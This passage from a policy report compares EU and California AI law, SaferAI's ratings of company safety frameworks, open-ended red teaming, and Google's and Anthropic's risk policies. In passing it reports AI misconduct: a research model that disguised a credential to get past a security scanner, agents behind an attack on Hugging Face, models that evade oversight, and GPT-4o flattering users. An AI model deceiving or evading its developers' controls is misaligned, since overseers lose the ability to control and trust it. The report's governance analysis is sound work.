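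A system's legal status can thus change after release without any change to the system. Suppose a photo editor goes on sale with a filter that blocks every known way of undressing people in images, and three months later users find a prompt that gets past it. The editor was legal at release, but the company now has to correct the misuse, and if it does nothing, it may be offering a banned product. Few tiers in the company frameworks work this way, because they mostly grade the capability and treat safeguards as the response to it.

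The law doesn't set a maximum failure rate for filters. A filter that misses one attempt in 100,000 sounds adequate, but at a million attempts a day it would let through ten images daily (the numbers are invented). The Omnibus requires measures that match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood, which leaves regulators and courts to decide whether to set a number.

National regulators and the AI Office share enforcement, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The AI Office is responsible for Grok because Grok is part of a very large platform and runs on its owner's models. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that, on the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services. It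 sent these requests for information under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which it had also used in January to open an investigation into X over Grok. The Commission's guidelines on the new ban were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, argued that removing images after the harm is done is not enough. According to Mediafax's *UE interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” cu inteligență artificială* (2026), she warned that the Commission would not hesitate to act against companies that did too little. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, expected the ban to make such images harder to produce and to force large companies, at least, to think more about safeguards.

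Critics doubt that the ban will reach the rest. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) cites a concern that many national authorities lack the legal powers to enforce it. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, objected that victims must show they are identifiable in the image, which makes protection harder to get. Her objection is serious for pictures that show a real body but no face. The ban will probably have the most effect on well-known companies with offices in Europe, whose tools also reach the most people. A small app run from elsewhere can reappear under a new name, which is presumably why the Commission wrote to the app stores.

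### California's definition by outcome

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which came into effect in January 2026, defines catastrophic risk by outcome, whereas the EU AI Act uses risk classes and a list of uses. The outcome must be more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses a similar threshold.

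Fifty deaths meet SB 53's definition only if the model also did at least one of these things: gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaped the control of its developer or user. This list makes the definition less suited to unanticipated capabilities than one that counted deaths from any cause.

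The cases in this report come out differently under the two laws:

| Case | EU rules for models | EU rules for systems | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person uses a released model to crash the markets | Could count as a systemic risk | No listed use fits | Not covered, because a person is directing it |
| A chatbot flatters millions of users | Mental health is one of the code's examples | Mostly outside the listed uses | Not covered, because there is no single incident |
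| An image generator undresses strangers | Also one of the code's examples | Banned since December 2026 | Not covered |
| An unreleased model breaks into another company | Mostly outside the rules until release | Outside the rules | Covered if the potential harm is large enough |

The EU's duty to look for systemic risks already applies to a released model, so the company must respond to an unlisted capability even if nobody has changed the model's class. The lists of uses and bans work much less well for such capabilities. Legislators addressed intimate imagery only after a scandal, when a suitable bill was available.

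California's SB 53 is stronger than the EU AI Act on models that a company uses only internally. The AI Act mostly applies once a company puts a model on the market, so it probably would not have covered Internal Model 1, the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report, normally within 15 days, if a model deceives them to get round their controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. That duty might not have covered Internal Model 1 either, because its agents mostly wrote down what they were doing. It fits OpenAI's long-running model better, because that model disguised a credential to get past a security scanner, although OpenAI could argue that a maths project did not make a catastrophe more likely.

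The two laws also differ in what a regulator can do next. The Commission has been able to fine model makers since August 2026, and it can ask them to withdraw a dangerous model. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but mainly when a company fails to make required disclosures or reports, or to follow its own framework. A company that commits to very little in its framework can easily follow it.

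## How twelve company frameworks look for dangers not on their lists

Very few AI companies have promised in their frameworks to look for dangers that are not on their lists. SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and gave none more than 10% for plans to find unknown risks before release. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since rewritten their frameworks. Google added lower levels beneath some of its existing ones, while Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause and began to rely more on regular reports.

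### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

SaferAI chose the twelve companies that had kept a promise from the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish a framework. It took its criteria from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which adapts methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the process.

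A company gets 0% on a criterion that its framework leaves out, 10% for a bare acknowledgement and 100% for an exemplary treatment. The scores in between are 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will". One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and a second scored governance. Two others then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

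| Company | Overall | Finding unknown risks before release | Finding new risks after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 0% | 5% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 63% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 10% | 5% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 7% | 5% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% |
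| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 25% |

The median overall score is 18%. SaferAI deliberately set a demanding standard, and it accepts that low scores may be natural in such a young industry. It calculates that a company could score 54% overall by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. Doing so would earn 75% in governance but only 10% in finding unknown risks before release, because no company has written anything better to copy.

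The overall ranking is a poor measure of how companies handle unexpected risks. The search for unknown risks before release counts for 5% of the total, so a perfect plan for it would have raised Anthropic's score only from 34% to 39%.

### What a high score required

For full marks, a company had to commit to two searches before release, one by its own staff and one by outsiders. It also had to describe the time, resources and access each team would get, and explain why it had the right expertise. Either search could look for a new kind of danger or for a new route to a familiar one. The staff search counted for 70% of the score and the outside search for 30%.

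Amazon got 10% for both the staff search and the outside search because it showed some awareness that expert red teamers, people who attack a model to find its faults, might come across new risks. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, made a similar remark, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". G42 and NVIDIA each got 10% for the staff search and nothing for the outside search, for a combined score of 7%. None of the three companies described how it would search. OpenAI had once promised to search for "unknown unknowns", but dropped that promise from the version of its framework that SaferAI scored.

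Meta did much better on finding risks after release. It promised regular workshops and threat-modelling exercises with experts, and was willing to add "entirely new risk domains" and design tests for them. But it would add a domain only if a model could carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, so an ability that made half of an attack much easier would not qualify.

### What the scores can and cannot show

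SaferAI scored documents, so a company that searches for unknown risks without promising to do so gets no credit. OpenAI's framework scored 0%, even though Campos and colleagues thought the company's published tests of GPT-4o were a good foundation for searching a model for new hazards. Anthropic described open-ended testing in a 2022 research paper, but SaferAI gave no credit for work that the company might since have stopped. This is a fair way to measure commitments, but a low score doesn't show that a company wasn't looking for unknown risks.

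The scores can also make a company look better than it is. SaferAI points out that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its tests, although xAI had promised in its framework to share the results. A company can score well by describing a process in detail, even if the process works badly.

The scoring involves judgement too, since people can disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. Results also depend on what a rater counts. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead because it looked only at the frameworks. SaferAI's staff wrote most of the proposal behind the criteria, and SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. It disclosed its work for G42, and the conflict of interest hardly affects the result for unknown risks, where G42 got 7%.

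The scores are also out of date for several companies. SaferAI used Anthropic's policy from May 2025, and the 2026 revisions by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI came too late to be scored. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice now have to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names, regardless of what they committed to in older frameworks.

### Open-ended red teaming

In ordinary red teaming, testers start from a known danger, for example by trying to get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. In open-ended red teaming, they explore the model without a fixed list of dangers and report anything that worries them. Campos and colleagues want developers to do this systematically, with both staff and outsiders, and to promise not to suppress what the outsiders find. SaferAI gave all twelve companies 0% for that promise.

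When a developer finds worrying results, it sorts them in stages and looks more closely at those that hold up. For a serious one, it builds a risk model, which breaks the path from the AI model's ability to the harm into measurable steps, and experts estimate how likely each step is. The developer then sets two linked thresholds, as it does for listed dangers, one for the model's ability and one for how well the safeguards must work once the model has that ability. If the safeguards fall short, the developer stops development until they are good enough.

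One of the paper's examples is context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In a hypothetical case invented here, a developer removes dangerous virology papers from its training data and concludes that the model cannot help anyone make a virus. A red teamer then pastes forty papers into the conversation, and the model works out a method from them. Biological weapons were on the developer's list, but this route was not in its risk model. The developer now has to test the model with the papers in its context and stop relying on the filtering.

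The developer can prepare most of its risk assessment before it finishes training a model, but open-ended red teaming needs a model to test. This testing therefore tends to fall in the weeks before launch, when staff are busiest.

More testing helps only if the testers recognise what they find. Suppose one conversation in 2,000 would reveal a certain danger, and a team holds 5,000 conversations. The chance that at least one reveals it is about 92%. If the testers notice the danger only one time in ten that it appears, their chance of finding it falls to 22%. GPT-4o's testers had this problem with sycophancy in April 2025.

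Campos and colleagues also want each developer to set a limit on the harm it will accept before it sets any capability thresholds. One of their examples is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Such a limit can cover unanticipated abilities because it doesn't specify how the damage happens. If a newly discovered ability raises the chance to 15%, the company has exceeded its limit even if the ability wasn't on any list. But someone has to estimate the 15%, which is hardest for a danger people have only just noticed. None of the twelve companies has set a limit with numbers for both probability and severity.

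### What risk managers still cannot do

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still lists unknown risks among the unsolved problems. Engineers have good methods for finding hazards, such as asking what would happen if each quantity in a system were higher, lower or absent. But they developed these methods for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour, which general-purpose models lack.

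Other tools also have limits. Lists of known risks help people avoid blind spots, but a long list can look complete when it isn't. Databases of past incidents cannot include events that have never happened. Campos and colleagues suggest sorting early findings with fishbone diagrams, which trace an event back to its possible causes. But Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning that these diagrams are poorly suited to analyzing interactions such as competition between companies.

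Some harms also appear only after other companies have built products on a model and many people are using them. Testers who have only the model can easily miss these harms, no matter how open-ended their instructions are. Ziosi and colleagues therefore ask how developers can anticipate such harms early, but they chose not to propose solutions.

Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI worked on this paper, the proposal by Campos and colleagues, and the study of the twelve frameworks, so the three papers are not independent evidence that a gap exists. The main evidence for the gap is the frameworks themselves, which anyone can read.

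### Google's Critical and Tracked Capability Levels

Google DeepMind has dealt with surprises mainly by adding levels. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, kept this level and added a lower kind of level.

Google's framework has two kinds of capability level. The higher kind is the Critical Capability Level, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set one, Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to that harm and the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. It has five Critical levels, one each for weapons, hacking and manipulation, and two for AI research. The lower kind, the new Tracked Capability Level, is for harm that is significant but not severe. Google also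 sets alert thresholds slightly below its Critical levels, to warn it that a model may reach a Critical level before the next full assessment.

| What the model reaches | What Google does |
|---|---|
| Alert threshold | Assesses how close the model is to the Critical level and writes a response plan |
| Tracked level | Applies safeguards in proportion to the danger and assesses the risk that remains |
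| Critical level | Does the same with stronger safeguards, writes a safety case and applies a recommended level of security or justifies another |

At either level, an internal body must normally accept the remaining risk before a public release. Google can also respond to an alert by moving the alert threshold, if it judges that the model is still far from the Critical level. This is sensible when a test has turned out to be too easy, but outsiders would have trouble telling whether the company moved the threshold for that reason or to keep its next model from triggering an alert.

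Google has only two Tracked levels so far. One covers help with smaller weapons attacks. The other applies when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Classification at this level is therefore precautionary by definition. Google must then reassess the risk periodically, including the risk from sensitive internal uses. OpenAI's long-running research model, which worked around a security scanner, might plausibly have qualified for such a level.

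Google's manipulation level, which it calls exploratory, covers models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. Google notes that this harm develops relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, but it treats this only as a reason to avoid very expensive security and keeps the level. GPT-4o's flattery would probably still have fallen outside the level, because nobody was misusing the model and the harm was not clearly severe. A Tracked level for manipulation would have fit better, but Google has not written one.

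Google must run a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to the public. It repeats the assessment for a later version if that version has meaningful new abilities or performs much better, and if Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To find out, it usually checks new versions after further training, using general benchmarks and sometimes lighter forms of its danger tests.

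These rules work well when the model changes, but less well for a later gain like the one in the invented practice break-ins, where an outsider wrote better software for the same model. Neither condition would apply there, because the developer had not produced a new version. Google tries to avoid this situation by testing models with the sort of software people are likely to build. It also monitors released models, but says only that it "may" update its assessments as a result. Google's first framework set a regular interval for testing, but SaferAI notes that the company later removed it.

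Google also lets itself consider other companies' models. If a rival's model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. That may well be true of a single release, but several companies' models often gain an ability at about the same time, as happened with hacking in 2026, and each company could then reason that its own contribution was small. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can rise unnoticed this way.

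For dangers that have no level in its framework, Google promises to "continue to assess" whether other kinds of severe risk may arise, and to review the framework at least once a year. This is more than most of the twelve companies had promised. The promise would probably still score low on SaferAI's criteria, because Google doesn't describe a search team or that team's methods and access to models.

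### Anthropic's move to Risk Reports

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has main sections on industry-wide recommendations, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Risk Reports and governance. The AI Safety Levels, which previously organised the policy, now have an appendix of notes.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains the main change. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause the development and release of a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place before the model reached the next level. It also turned some of the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a company that stops alone may fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. It did not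 lower any safeguards already in place.

In return, Anthropic promised Risk Reports that assess the overall danger from its models and don't just describe the tests on each one. The Roadmap lists goals for its safety work. By April, Anthropic reported that it had met two of them, by launching a set of ambitious research projects and by completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both goals concern the company's own work, so outsiders can't learn from them how dangerous a model may become before Anthropic has to stop.

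Anthropic later gave outsiders a larger role in version 3.2 of its framework, at the end of April. Since then, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. The framework had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

### Fixed tiers or case-by-case reports

A fixed tier commits a company to act before it knows how burdensome the action will be. When OpenAI's on-call staff learned of the agents' message board in June 2026, they had no such commitment to follow and let the evaluation continue. Anthropic had made such a commitment for Claude Opus 4 and applied the higher level even though the test results were unclear.

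Fixed tiers also make it easier for outsiders to notice when a company changes course. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments when it dropped the pledge to pause. They could reach that view only because the pledge was specific. When a company concludes in a Risk Report that the danger is acceptable, critics have much less to compare with its later conduct. Mowshowitz also asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot.

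Holden Karnofsky (2026) defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He led the work on the new policy and had pushed for the change for about a year. He accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", or making commitments it could not later abandon, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he thinks some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. This claim needs independent support because he is defending his own project.

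Fixed tiers have not always bound the companies that wrote them. SaferAI found that Anthropic loosened its ASL-3 requirements for protection against insiders one week before releasing Opus 4, the first model subject to them. xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision replaced a threshold that mentioned doubling the pace of AI progress with one about "substantially accelerating" it. If companies rewrite tiers that are about to constrain them, replacing fixed tiers with a report that openly explains each decision may lose less than it seems to.

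Reports can also cover things that a tier leaves out. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for known weapons because of a gap in safeguards, which a tier based only on ability would not have reflected. Anthropic also relied on judgement rather than a tier when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview.

But a company could describe a new danger thoroughly in a report, call the risk acceptable and leave the model on sale. The company also decides what to investigate. Outside reviewers can help more with this if they are free to look for dangers the company did not mention than if they only check its reasoning about the ones it did.

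Anthropic's argument about competitors is harder to settle. If less careful companies would overtake it during a pause, pausing alone might make things worse. But any company can believe it is the careful one, and if they all reason this way, none of them will pause. The old pledge would at least have required Anthropic to make this argument about a particular model, with evidence about its rivals, when it wanted to go ahead.

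A company can also decide in advance how to respond to a danger without specifying what the danger is. OpenAI's new rule about pausing after a severe alert applies whatever the alert is about. A developer could write a similar rule for open-ended red teaming. For example, if testers found a plausible new route to mass harm, the developer would limit the capability to vetted customers until it had finished a risk model. This rule would often restrict access unnecessarily, because many alarming findings would turn out to be minor, and the company would still have to decide which ones were plausible.
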